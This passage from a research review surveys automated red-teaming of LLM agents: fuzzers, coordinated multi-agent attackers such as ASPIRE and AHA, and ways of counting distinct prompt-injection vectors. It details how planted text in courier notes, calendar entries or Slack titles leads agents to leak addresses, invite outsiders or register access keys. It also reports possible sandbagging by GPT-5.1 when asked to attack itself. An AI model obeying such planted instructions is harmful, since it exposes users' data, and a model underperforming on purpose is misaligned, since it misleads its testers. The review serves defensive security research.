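The full test took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, or about 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application. ChainFuzzer found three flaws per million tokens and took 19 minutes on average to find the first flaw in an application.

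### What the 365 flaws are

In 225 of the 365 cases, the test value was in the user's own request, so the attacker is the user. As in the STAC cases, the harm depends on who owns the machine. A company's server is at risk, but many people run assistants such as OpenClaw on their own computers, where they would be attacking their own machines.

The other 140 flaws began with outside content, such as a web page, but ChainFuzzer still wrote and repaired the user's request to take the agent through a particular chain. These cases show that a stranger's text can reach a sink when a user asks for exactly those steps, but not how often real users ask for them.

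The evidence required for a flaw also varied with the type of sink.

| Sink | Flaws | From outside content | What the oracle requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command | 121 | 39 | The test value influences the command |
| Request sent by the server | 97 | 53 | The test value influences the destination, and the destination is an internal address |
| Program code | 79 | 26 | The test value influences the code, and the expected effect occurs |
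| Database query | 45 | 16 | The test value influences the query, and an effect such as extra rows or a telltale error occurs |
| Template | 23 | 6 | The test value influences the template, and the expected effect appears in the output |

For commands, the largest group, the oracle checks little more than whether tainted data reached the sink. A tool meant to run the user's commands will meet this condition whenever it works properly. The oracle also doesn't require evidence that any sandbox failed to prevent harm.

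Only 48 of the 365 flaws both began with outside content and required an observed effect at a code, database or template sink to count. These 48 are the strongest evidence that a stranger could cause harm, though for some of them the observed effect may have been a database error. The other 317 may still be real, because a command that a web page can influence is dangerous whether or not anyone has seen it do damage.

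Fewer than 365 repairs are also needed. There were only 199 dangerous tools, so many of the flaws must share a tool, and a proper check inside one tool could remove several flaws at once. The paper reports no confirmations from developers and no CVE identifiers. Thirteen of its 20 applications were also in the AgentFuzz study, but the researchers didn't run AgentFuzz on the versions they tested, so the two totals can't show which method is better.

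### What access to the source code adds

| System | What the tester needs | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | Source code and a running copy | Match in meaning, and distance to the sink |
| ChainFuzzer | Source code and a running copy | The point where a trace departs from the intended chain |
| VeriGrey | A running copy with logged tool calls | New tools, new steps between tools and new sequences |
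| AgentVigil | Use of the agent, and a way to check the outcome | Success rate, and tasks that no earlier text had compromised |

AgentVigil needs the least access. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes the fuzzer from *AgentFuzzer* under another name. The fuzzer's only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. To make this feedback more useful, it tests each attack text on many tasks and scores a text higher if it succeeds on a task where all earlier texts failed.

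On AgentDojo with o3-mini as the target, handwritten attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time, AgentVigil's starting collection 63 per cent, and the collection after ten rounds of fuzzing 71 per cent. Most of the improvement came from better starting texts rather than from fuzzing. The refined texts didn't transfer to every model. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them succeeded 3 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the handwritten attacks, so an owner who changes the model has to repeat the fuzzing.

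With the source code, a tester can concentrate on the tools that contain a dangerous operation, which were 199 out of 998 in ChainFuzzer's case. AgentFuzz can also work out the exact keyword that a condition requires, which a blackbox fuzzer would have to guess. When the test succeeds, the developer learns which line needs a check. However, someone has to get each application running and connect the fuzzer to it, which limited AgentFuzz in the comparison with TaintP2X.

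Logging tool calls is much easier, and in VeriGrey's tests it was enough to improve the search. But a list of tool names is a crude record of behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools the tests have used divided by the number available, and warns that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. A test in which a customer looks up her own order 1042 gets full credit for `query_orders` without trying order 1043.

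*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) adds permissions to the coverage measure. It represents an application as a graph that records which tools each agent may use, which tools it must not use, and which agents can pass work to one another. Coverage also includes the forbidden links, so it suits security testing better than a count of the tools the agent normally uses.

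*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models to extract each agent's tasks and the possible sequences of agents from an application's code. Its fuzzer then favours tests that cover new tasks or sequences. It found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems in 16 applications. In one video-making program, for example, the last agent could never finish because the settings forbade any agent to take two turns in a row. These were functional failures, not attacks, so the study doesn't establish that favouring new tasks and sequences also finds security flaws. There is no standard measure of whether an agent has been tested enough, and according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers decide this project by project.

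### Flaws with no predefined sink

A search that starts from a list of dangerous functions can't find harm done by functions that aren't on the list. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, describes an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Its developers limited each download to 30 seconds and each conversation to about ten messages, but the agent never deleted the files. An attacker could keep opening new conversations and making ordinary downloads until the disk was full and the agent stopped working.

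The fuzzer AgentDoS looks for operations that store data and works out whether the agent releases the data after one request, at the end of the conversation, or never. This determines whether an attacker has to fill the memory or disk with one large request or can do so gradually over many. The fuzzer's oracle checks whether the agent still responds. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents. On the study's benchmark, AgentFuzz detected only 7.9 per cent of the flaws.

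Some failures happen without an attacker. *No Attack Required* (2026) tests skills by making harmless requests and checking whether the agent breaks the rules in the skill's description. These rules are written in ordinary language and differ from skill to skill, so no general list of dangerous functions could replace them.

A search for sinks would also miss the support assistant's two flaws. An order number has to be a whole number, and Liu and colleagues classed sinks that accept only whole numbers as secure. This is correct for code injection, since a whole number can't contain code, but it doesn't protect order 1043. The packing list leaks through `attach_file` and `send_reply`, and ChainFuzzer's list of dangerous operations includes neither attaching a file nor sending a message. VeriGrey could find both flaws, but only if the tester had already thought of "a customer receives someone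 else's address" as a goal and written a check for it.

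## How coordinated agents divide the attacker's work

VeriGrey and the other fuzzers use a model to write attack texts, but a fixed program decides which text to vary next and when to stop. Several systems from 2026 give those decisions to models as well, and split the work among agents with different jobs.

### What counts as coordination

In a coordinated team, each agent has its own role and its own context (the text in its prompt), and the agents share evidence. Suppose testers want to know whether a courier's note can make the support assistant send a customer's address to a stranger. One agent writes the note and another reads the trace. If the assistant never read the note, the second agent reports this, and the first agent moves the note instead of rewording it. Without coordination, a single agent could write a note, read the assistant's reply and try again, keeping the whole history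 in one growing conversation. Ten copies of that agent in parallel would try ten times as many notes, but no copy would learn from another's failures.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which divides the attacker's work among three agents (a router, an attacker and a digester). The agents run as separate Claude Code sessions and can't see each other's conversations. Each writes its output to a file, and an ordinary program copies the relevant parts into the next agent's prompt.

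The router reads short summaries of a library of attack strategies and chooses up to three that suit the task. The attacker then attempts the task up to ten times, using the chosen strategies, a digest of what has worked on other tasks against the same target, and its own earlier attempts. When all the tasks are finished, the digester updates the library. A success can add an example to an existing strategy, widen the range of cases that strategy covers, or start a new strategy. Repeated failures narrow the range, so even a run with no successes improves the library.

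Giving the attacker only part of the library also saves money, because every attempt resends the attacker's whole context to the model. The router shortened the attacker's input by 43 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 61 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate fell by 1.2 points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 with Sonnet.

### The common roles

The systems use different names for their agents, but most of the work falls into seven roles.

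| Role | What it does | In a test of the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Lists the target's tools, data sources and possible harms | Notes that `query_orders` returns the courier's text and `send_reply` can carry an address out |
| Hypothesis | States how the target might fail | The courier's note can influence who receives an address |
| Test construction | Writes the planted text and, in some systems, the user's request | Puts a harmless marked note in order 1042 and asks where the parcel is |
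| Execution | Runs the target from a clean state and records the trace | Submits the ticket to a test copy of the shop |
| Judgement | Decides whether the harm occurred | Searches the replies for the invented customer's street name |
| Criticism | Explains a failure, or questions a success | Reports that the assistant read the note but ignored it |
| Memory | Keeps lessons for later tests | Records that text in the courier's field reaches the prompt |

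One agent can fill several roles, and some roles don't need a model. A short program can run the target, and in this example another program can judge the result.

Dividing the roles also makes it possible to limit what each attacker agent can do. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that looks for flaws in conventional software. A central agent gives the analyst agents tools for reading code and security documents. Only the agents that carry out an attack get a command line, which runs in an isolated container, and another agent checks each command before it runs. This precaution is sensible because an agent that reads a stranger's code could follow instructions hidden in it.

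Co-RedTeam also has a planner that keeps a list of steps, each marked as planned, done or blocked, so the agents don't keep repeating failed commands. The system reproduced more than 60 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its exploitation tests. Its targets were ordinary codebases, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that pass through a model.

### ASPIRE

VeriGrey requires the tester to supply the attacker's goals. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system whose agents choose the goals themselves.

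ASPIRE starts by reading the target's description and tool list, without running anything. From these it builds a behaviour graph, a map of the routes by which a stranger's text might cause harm. In the support assistant, one route would run from the courier's field through `query_orders` to the prompt, then through the model's planning to `send_reply` and a delivered message. Each link has a status, such as untested, supported, blocked or conditional. A link can also be saturated, meaning further tests are unlikely to reveal much.

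The paper illustrates the graph with text planted in a calendar entry. The agent read the entry in all four tests and sent an unauthorised email in two. A confirmation step blocked one route, and the testers had not yet tried the route into the agent's memory. The graph therefore records what the testers have observed and what they still have to try. It doesn't describe the model's internal workings.

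Before anyone writes an attack text, ASPIRE's experts propose a test skeleton:

z = (*C*, *M*, *E*)

*C* is the consequence, *M* the method of injection and *E* the environment that holds the planted text. For the support assistant, *C* could be "a stranger receives an address", *M* "text that resembles a routine delivery instruction" and *E* "the courier's field". Another agent expands the skeleton into a complete test by adding an ordinary user request, *T*, and the planted text, *P*, so the experts can compare ideas without focusing on wording.

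Two experts, Explore and Exploit, propose the tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences that no test has yet confirmed. The Exploit expert works on attempts that partly succeeded, repeats successful ones, and checks whether they also work from another place or by another method. Each expert proposes up to eight tests a round for eight rounds, so a run has at most 128 tests.

After each test, a model judges how far the attack got. If the agent never read the planted text, the Explore expert is instructed to change the route or the user's request, because new wording in the same place wouldn't help. Confirming a flaw requires more than the model's judgment. Fixed rules must establish that the consequence occurred, for example that the right tool ran with the expected arguments, and the trace must link the consequence to the planted text.

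ASPIRE also keeps a strategy memory between runs. It stores lessons about how to search, such as when to give up on a place where the target keeps refusing, but not the attack texts. Each lesson records when it applies, and the experts can ignore it if the current target behaves differently. Across four attacker models, this memory raised the success rate by about seven points on average.

#### What ASPIRE found

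The main target was an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. He and colleagues tested it in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and in AgentDyn, a newer set of more complex shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. With Gemini 3.7 Flash also running the attackers, 52.4 per cent of ASPIRE's tests succeeded on AgentDojo and 37.8 per cent on AgentDyn. Success rates depended heavily on the attacker model. The other three attacker models reached only 24 to 27 per cent on AgentDojo, and 25 to 42 per cent on AgentDyn.

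The successful tests covered 96 different combinations of consequence, method and environment. In one, the planted text was in the title of an empty Slack channel, and the agent took email addresses from the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. In another, the agent registered an outsider's access key on GitHub, which gave the outsider lasting access to private code. A test that looked only for immediate damage could have missed this.

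ASPIRE's successful attacks reached the agents through all 27 environments and 60 of the 61 tools that read data. The paper's headline figure of 98.4 per cent for tools counts only these data-reading tools. The attacks used only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, and on AgentDyn only 27 of 63. According to He and colleagues, many AgentDyn tools work only after several earlier steps. The unused tools may be safe, or ASPIRE may have failed to complete those steps. Model fees were $0.23 to $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability.

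#### The comparison with a free-form agent

The researchers also let a general-purpose agent attack the same target without the graph or the experts, and it never succeeded. VeriGrey and another published attacker succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of tests. VeriGrey had reached 67.8 per cent on AgentDojo when the researchers ran it against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer model resists this kind of attack much better.

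These zeros don't show that coordination made the difference, because the rival methods were tested under tighter constraints. They had to work with the benchmarks' fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE wrote both the user's request and the planted text, and could choose which consequence to pursue. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, which invites the agent to act on what the calendar contains. ASPIRE's results show which routes are open when users make suitable requests, but not how often users make them.

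ASPIRE's success rate is also a poor measure of how well a target resists attack, because ASPIRE chooses its own tests and a higher rate can mean that it chose better ones. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the rate rose from 35.4 to 47.7 per cent when the researchers protected the agent with Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted. One of their explanations is that clear refusals helped the experts abandon bad ideas sooner.

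Removing parts of ASPIRE gives more direct evidence about the division of labour. When a single general-purpose model replaced the two experts but kept the graph, the success rate fell from 52.4 to 34.7 per cent on AgentDojo and from 37.8 to 25.2 per cent on AgentDyn. The Explore expert alone found 81 distinct combinations, with 40.0 per cent of its tests succeeding, and the Exploit expert alone found 24, with 45.5 per cent succeeding. Together they found 96, but this may partly reflect a larger budget, because the pair ran twice as many tests as either expert alone if each kept its usual quota.

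Without the graph, success fell to zero in all seven areas of work. He and colleagues conclude that models can't find multi-step routes without such a graph. But if the graph only guided the search, some attacks would probably still succeed by chance without it. The experts are instructed to attach a path from the graph to each test, so removing the graph may have mainly disabled the system rather than taken away guidance.

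### Agent Hacks Agents

When a stored attack stops working, a tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack's text just doesn't suit the new task. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, a system that stores explanations of attacks. Each explanation, called a vulnerability concept, states why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what observation would prove the explanation wrong.

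One concept is that an agent accepts a claim of ownership without proof. This can be exploited when nothing independently authorises the privileged action. If the agent does check who the owner is, the concept is wrong.

Each round of AHA's search has five steps:

1. A researcher agent chooses a task. It also decides whether to look for a new mechanism, develop a promising one, try a confirmed one on a different kind of task, or retest a doubtful one.
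2. A second agent writes down a hypothesis and the evidence that would refute it.
3. A third agent writes an attack to test that hypothesis.
4. An ordinary program runs the attack in a new sandbox, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether it succeeded.
5. A fourth agent compares the trace with the hypothesis and marks it confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

The order of steps 2 and 3 stops the agents from inventing an explanation after a success. Suppose the agents hypothesize that the support assistant obeys the courier's notes. The assistant sends a stranger's address, but the trace shows that it mistyped the order number and never used the note. The test has exposed a real failure without confirming the hypothesis.

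After every ten rounds, a critic with a fresh context reviews the collection for gaps, weak hypotheses and attacks that the judge accepted even though they exposed no real weakness.

#### When an explanation counts

A concept needs at least three confirmations before AHA accepts it. It must also satisfy

(confirmed + 1) / (observed + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where "observed" counts only the tests with a conclusive result. The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half when there are few tests.

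| Confirmed | Observed | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | No, too few confirmations |
| 3 | 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 5/8 = 0.63 | Yes |

At least one of the confirming tests must also have been a successful attack. The others can support the explanation without causing the full harm.

This is a fairly low bar, because an explanation that holds in only half of its tests still has a 31 per cent chance of at least three confirmations in the first four. What counts as confirmation also depends on a model's judgement. Testing whether the concepts work on new tasks is the better check, and Mao and colleagues did this separately.

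#### Results on new tasks

The targets were Claude Code and Codex, each running MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in turn instead of its usual models. Testing each combination on three benchmarks gave 18 settings. AHA accepted 117 concepts, which the researchers sorted into eight families. The largest family was claimed authorisation, with 29 concepts across 15 settings. The second largest, with 23 concepts, was harm split across steps that each look harmless. AHA searched each setting separately, so similar concepts can be counted more than once.

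For the main test, Mao and colleagues froze the concepts and allowed one attack on each new task, with no feedback. AHA succeeded in 47.0 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32.8 per cent for the strongest of five rival search methods. The researchers also replayed the benchmark creators' published attacks. The table gives average attack success rates across the three target models.

| Benchmark | Target agent | AHA | Best rival search in this row | Published attacks |
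|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Claude Code | 77.4 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| AgentHazard | Codex | 74.8 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| AgentDyn | Claude Code | 25.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| AgentDyn | Codex | 20.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| DTap | Claude Code | 47.6 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| DTap | Codex | 36.7 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

On DTap, a collection of simulated workplaces, the published attacks, used without any search, did slightly better than AHA. They average 37.0 per cent across all six rows, higher than any rival search method. AHA's lead over the best alternative is therefore 10 points rather than 14.

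The largest success rates come from AgentHazard, where the attacker is the user and steers the agent over several messages. As with the STAC cases, some of these attacks may not cross a security boundary. AgentDyn gives better evidence about attacks by outsiders, because its attacks arrive in a tool's result and a program checks the outcome.

AHA's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while four of the five rivals searched with Qwen 3.7 Max. AutoRISE, the rival with the highest average, used the same models as AHA, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference between 47.0 and 32.8 per cent. The model did affect AHA's results, though. Against Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Pro, AHA succeeded on 85.6 per cent of AgentHazard tasks with its usual model but 70.0 per cent with Qwen, tying the best rival. With Qwen, it still had a clear lead on AgentDyn, 33.9 to 23.2 per cent, but led on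 DTap by only one attack out of 98.

AHA also needed fewer runs of the target than any rival, 1,228 across all the settings compared with 1,743 for AutoRISE. That count leaves out the work that the researcher agent and its assistants did for each run, so AHA didn't necessarily use less computing power.

#### What the hypothesis and the critic contribute

When AHA accepted any successful attack without checking the explanation, its average on new tasks fell by 13.4 points to 33.6 per cent, about the same as AutoRISE's. Most of AHA's advantage over AutoRISE therefore seems to come from testing explanations, and less from having several agents.

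Removing the critic from AHA lowered its success rate slightly during the search and more on new tasks afterwards. On AgentHazard, with Claude Code and MiniMax M2.7, the rate fell from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent during the search but by 17.8 points on new tasks. The 17.8-point drop was the largest in any of the 18 settings, compared with an average of 5.8 points. In three settings, AHA did slightly better without the critic.

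The concepts transferred fairly well to new targets. Concepts from one model, when used against another, succeeded 88 per cent as often as the new target's own concepts. Moving them between Claude Code and Codex lowered the success rate by six to nine points. They transferred less reliably to different tasks. Concepts from DTap succeeded in only 7.7 per cent of AgentDyn cases.

#### Using the explanations for repairs

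Identifying the condition that enables an attack also suggests what to fix. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family of concepts found on AgentHazard. One patch checks authorisation before a privileged action, and another checks the combined effect of several steps before allowing the next. Together the patches cut the attack success rate by 41.11 percentage points, from about 76 to 35 per cent. The best general defence, a model that screens incoming messages, left it at about 49 per cent.

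This is good evidence that the explanations identify something real. It's weaker evidence that the patched agents are safe, because the researchers replayed attacks that AHA had written before the patches existed. A new search against the patched agents could find attacks that get around the patches. The patches also worked unevenly. Attacks that used fictional framing or false signs of trust still succeeded far more often than the rest.

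### Who should explain a failure, and who should write the next attack

An attacker team could also ask the target why an attack failed. The target's context contains every instruction and tool result, and sometimes its own reasoning. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this helps.

They compared three arrangements on DTap tasks in telecoms, office workflows, customer records and coding. The targets were agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. In each comparison the same model filled every role, so the arrangements differed in which session did the work. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

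| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | User is the attacker | Attack hidden in outside content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | Separate attacker | 73.1 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| Target's own session | Separate attacker | 76.0 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| Target's own session | Target's own session | 53.7 | 42.8 | 46.2 |

The target was a better critic than an outsider, especially when the attack was hidden in external content. Such an attack may fail because the target never opened the document, or because it read the hidden text and ignored it. These failures look the same to an outsider, but each requires a different change.

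To see what made the target's explanations useful, Kang and colleagues removed its reasoning from the session and kept the rest of the history. With Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate fell from 31 to 17 per cent for hidden attacks and from 42 to 25 per cent for direct ones. With GPT-5.1, it fell from 82 to 67 per cent for hidden attacks and from 71 to 65 per cent for direct ones. The benefit may therefore come from the information, not the session itself. A separate critic that received the full reasoning might do as well, but none of the three arrangements includes one.

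#### Refusals

When the target also had to write the next attack, the average share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9 to 47.8 per cent. Agents differed widely. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw almost never refused when a separate session wrote the attack, but refused in 84.0 per cent of tasks when it had to write the attack against itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71 to 80 per cent of tasks under every arrangement.

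GPT-5.1's results in OpenAI's own agent framework are harder to explain. The model refused in only 3.6 per cent of tasks, yet its success rate on direct attacks fell from 85.5 to 60.6 per cent. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could, but they don't claim to know why it would do so. The separate attacker keeps a history of earlier attempts, and a simpler explanation may be that the target's session had less of that history to work from.

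A tester who uses the target to attack itself could mistake any of these failures for evidence that the target is secure. The same doubt applies to VeriGrey's low score against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tasks. The middle arrangement in the table again did best in all four settings, beating a separate critic by 5 to 11 points and the target attacking itself by 2 to 11. Second and third place swapped in three of the four settings, although the paper describes the ordering as unchanged. Letting the target write its own attacks also generally hurt results less than before, so the poor proposer in the paper's title may partly reflect the older models.

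The study is still missing the number of attempts allowed and the number of repeated runs, which its appendix lists among the details that the final version should specify. The detailed results tables for telecoms and office workflows are identical in every cell, so at least one must be wrong.

### Against one agent that retries

PIMiner comes closest to comparing a team with a single agent that retries. One version of its attacker had no strategy library or digest of other tasks, so it could see only its own attempts at the current task. Both this version and the full system had up to ten attempts at each task. The targets were four models from 2024 to 2026 that were not used to build the library.

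The full system's average success rate was 19.8 points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test set had only 21 tasks, so across four targets this amounts to roughly 15 more successful attacks. The memory didn't help much against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. PIMiner succeeded against it on only one of the 21 tasks, even with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker.

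Although the number of attempts was equal, this comparison was less fair than it looks. Wang and colleagues had built the library beforehand with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than either attacker. Building it took eight rounds of 20 tasks, with up to ten attempts per task, or as many as 1,600 attacks. The retrying agent had none of that experience. An owner who tests often can spread this work over many later tests, but it is still part of the work needed to get the result.

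The digest of other tasks is better evidence for sharing, because it comes from the test itself and improved the results even without the library from a stronger model. But a single agent could also keep such a digest, so the experiment supports shared memory more clearly than it supports separate roles.

A fair test of coordination would compare the coordinated agents with a single retrying agent that has the same model, notes, freedom to choose requests and total budget for model calls. None of these comparisons meets all four conditions. A single agent could also use AHA's most valuable feature, writing down a hypothesis before the attack. The best evidence that separate contexts help is the role-separation study, where the same model wrote better attacks from outside the target's session than from inside it.

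## When an attack vector counts as new

Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that automated attack tools will always find thousands of prompts that work, because no current model resists every attack. If so, a tester learns little about a particular product from a large total. The tester needs to know how many of the successful attacks are distinct, which depends on the criteria for treating two attacks as different.

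### Four senses of "new"

Suppose a fuzzer writes 1,000 versions of the courier's note for the support assistant, each asking in different words for a copy of the reply to go to `[OUTSIDE MAILBOX]`. Each time, `query_orders` returns the note, the model adds the outside mailbox as a recipient, and `send_reply` delivers a customer's home address to a stranger. All 1,000 successes share the same entry point, means of influence, path and consequence, so they count as one attack vector. Restricting `send_reply` to the customer's registered mailbox would block all of them.

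Later attacks could be new in four senses.

| What is new | Example | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The note says "a copy should also go to" instead of "please copy" | Whether a filter depends on particular words |
| Technique of influence | The note looks like an automatic notice, not a courier's request | Whether the model resists another kind of persuasion |
| Path through the system | The same text is in a help page, or the address leaves in an attachment | Where else the software needs a check |
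| Class of flaw | Nobody plants an instruction, and ordinary conversations fill the disk until the assistant stops | That the owner needs a different kind of protection |

An attack's technique, path and harm can vary separately. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition the company ran. One technique took two paths and caused two kinds of harm. It got a fake executive approval past an expenses assistant, and it made a supply assistant inflate an industrial order fiftyfold.

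Programs can easily measure differences in wording, but they have trouble recognising a technique. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) grouped attack texts by similarity, using a model told to represent how each text was built. Two texts that used the same techniques landed in the same group 98 per cent of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3 per cent of the time if they came from different benchmarks. Random pairs landed in the same group 15 per cent of the time. A program that looks for novelty in this way can therefore mistake a different author's style for a new technique.

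### Rules for counting flaws

Even after a tester has set aside the rewordings, the number of flaws depends on the counting rule. Suppose a campaign finds four ways for a customer's home address to reach a stranger:

- The courier's note adds the stranger as a recipient.
- A help page does the same.
- The stranger asks about order 1043, and the assistant answers.
- The stranger gets the assistant to attach the packing list.

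| Findings count as one flaw if they share | Flaws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sink | 1 | `send_reply` delivers the address every time |
| A root cause | 3 | `send_reply` accepts any recipient, the order lookup has no ownership check, and two tools share a folder |
| A fix | 1 or 3 | The owner can make three repairs, or have `send_reply` block any home address that isn't the recipient's |
| A CVE identifier | Probably 0 | The register mainly covers products that other people use, not one shop's own code |

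Counting by sink suits a fuzzer because a program can do it automatically. But the count doesn't show that the order lookup and the shared folder need different repairs. It can also be too high, since one faulty function that feeds ten sinks would count as ten flaws.

Root causes are more informative, but the tester has to decide how far back to trace them. The courier's note and the help page both work because `send_reply` accepts any recipient, and also because the model confuses data with instructions. A tester who traces attacks back to that confusion will count every prompt injection in every product as one flaw.

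The number of fixes is the closest measure of the developer's workload, although it can change with how the developer chooses to repair the flaws. The number of CVE identifiers should roughly match it, because CVE rules generally assign separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently. In practice, the number of identifiers also depends on who reports a flaw and whether the vendor responds. The AgentFuzz study listed 23 identifiers for its 34 flaws, and the ChainFuzzer study listed none for its 365.

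The most useful total in a report to a software owner is probably the number of root causes the owner can fix, listed with the paths that lead to each. The report can also include the raw number of successful attempts to show how easily the attack repeats.

### The larger collection and the weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks to train their models, so repeated attacks can do more than inflate a report. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment on this in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each attack that works and so makes similar attacks more likely. *PISmith* (2026) reports a 95 per cent success rate against GPT-5-nano on one agent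 benchmark, where every fixed attack in the comparison failed.

Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks to harden it, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
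| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that had looked twice as good produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it reuses the same trick on many tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections of attacks stopped gaining much variety early in training.

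#### How strong the evidence is

The two hijacking rates are 47.5 and 27.5 per cent, a gap of 20 points. If the two sets of 40 results were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106.

The 95 per cent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times that figure, or roughly −1 to 41 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

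The samples weren't independent, though, because both versions faced the same 40 tasks. The significance of the difference therefore depends on how far the two sets of hijacked tasks overlapped. If all 11 of the RL-Hammer version's hijacked tasks were among the other version's 19, the versions differed on eight tasks, always in the same direction. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 1 per cent of the time. If the sets didn't overlap at all, the split would be 19 to 11, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 20 per cent of the time.

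The researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. This is only slight evidence, because a coin tossed four times gives at least three heads 31 per cent of the time. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

Chance can also affect the outcome of a search. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran an automated search against GPT-4o-mini 28 times and found that outcomes varied eightfold depending on the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. A reliable comparison of attack tools therefore needs several runs of each.

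The comparison also doesn't isolate repetition as the cause. PISmith broke about 385 tasks, with an average of 19 successful attacks per broken task, while RL-Hammer broke about 187, with an average of 23. PISmith's collection was larger because it broke more tasks. The tools may also have differed in which techniques they found. A cleaner experiment would train on two collections of equal size, one with many techniques and one with few.

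*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a related study in which one team added attacks built on just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Another team, working on jailbreaks, kept the size of the training set fixed and found that covering more techniques improved resistance to unseen attacks. Together with these results, the experiment makes a reasonable case that variety in the training attacks matters, but it doesn't establish how much.

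#### PIPETTE

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique. The attacker model gets its usual reward when an attack works, and an extra reward if it hasn't found the technique before. Changing only the capitalization of an earlier attack should not earn the extra reward.

PIPETTE also trains the target agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Agents hardened by standard methods can instead learn to stop whenever they read something suspicious, which blocks the attack but abandons the user's task.

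On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded on average less than 0.5 per cent of the time against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded more often, on up to four of the 40 hard tasks (10 per cent) on the three models tested. With no attack under way, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. The difference is three tasks, and the safest reading is that the training did no visible harm.

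These figures reflect the more varied attacks and the new training method together, so they can't show how much either contributed. The agent's check can also fail when the user has asked the support assistant to follow the courier's instructions, because a harmful instruction from the courier can then look like part of the task.

### How often a target breaks, and in how many ways

A system that rewards new techniques needs a way to tell techniques apart. Damianakis and Psounis built a classification called PIAtlas for this. It groups attacks only by how their text is built, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. The classes come from a simplified account of the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part corresponds to one class.

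| Part of the text that changes | In the courier's note |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | The note adds a step to the assistant's task |
| Its apparent source | The note has the format of a system notice |
| Its legibility | The note is in another language |
| The reason to comply | The note claims that a manager has approved the copy |
| The situation | The note describes the conversation as a training exercise |
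| The form of the response | The note demands a reply in a fixed format |

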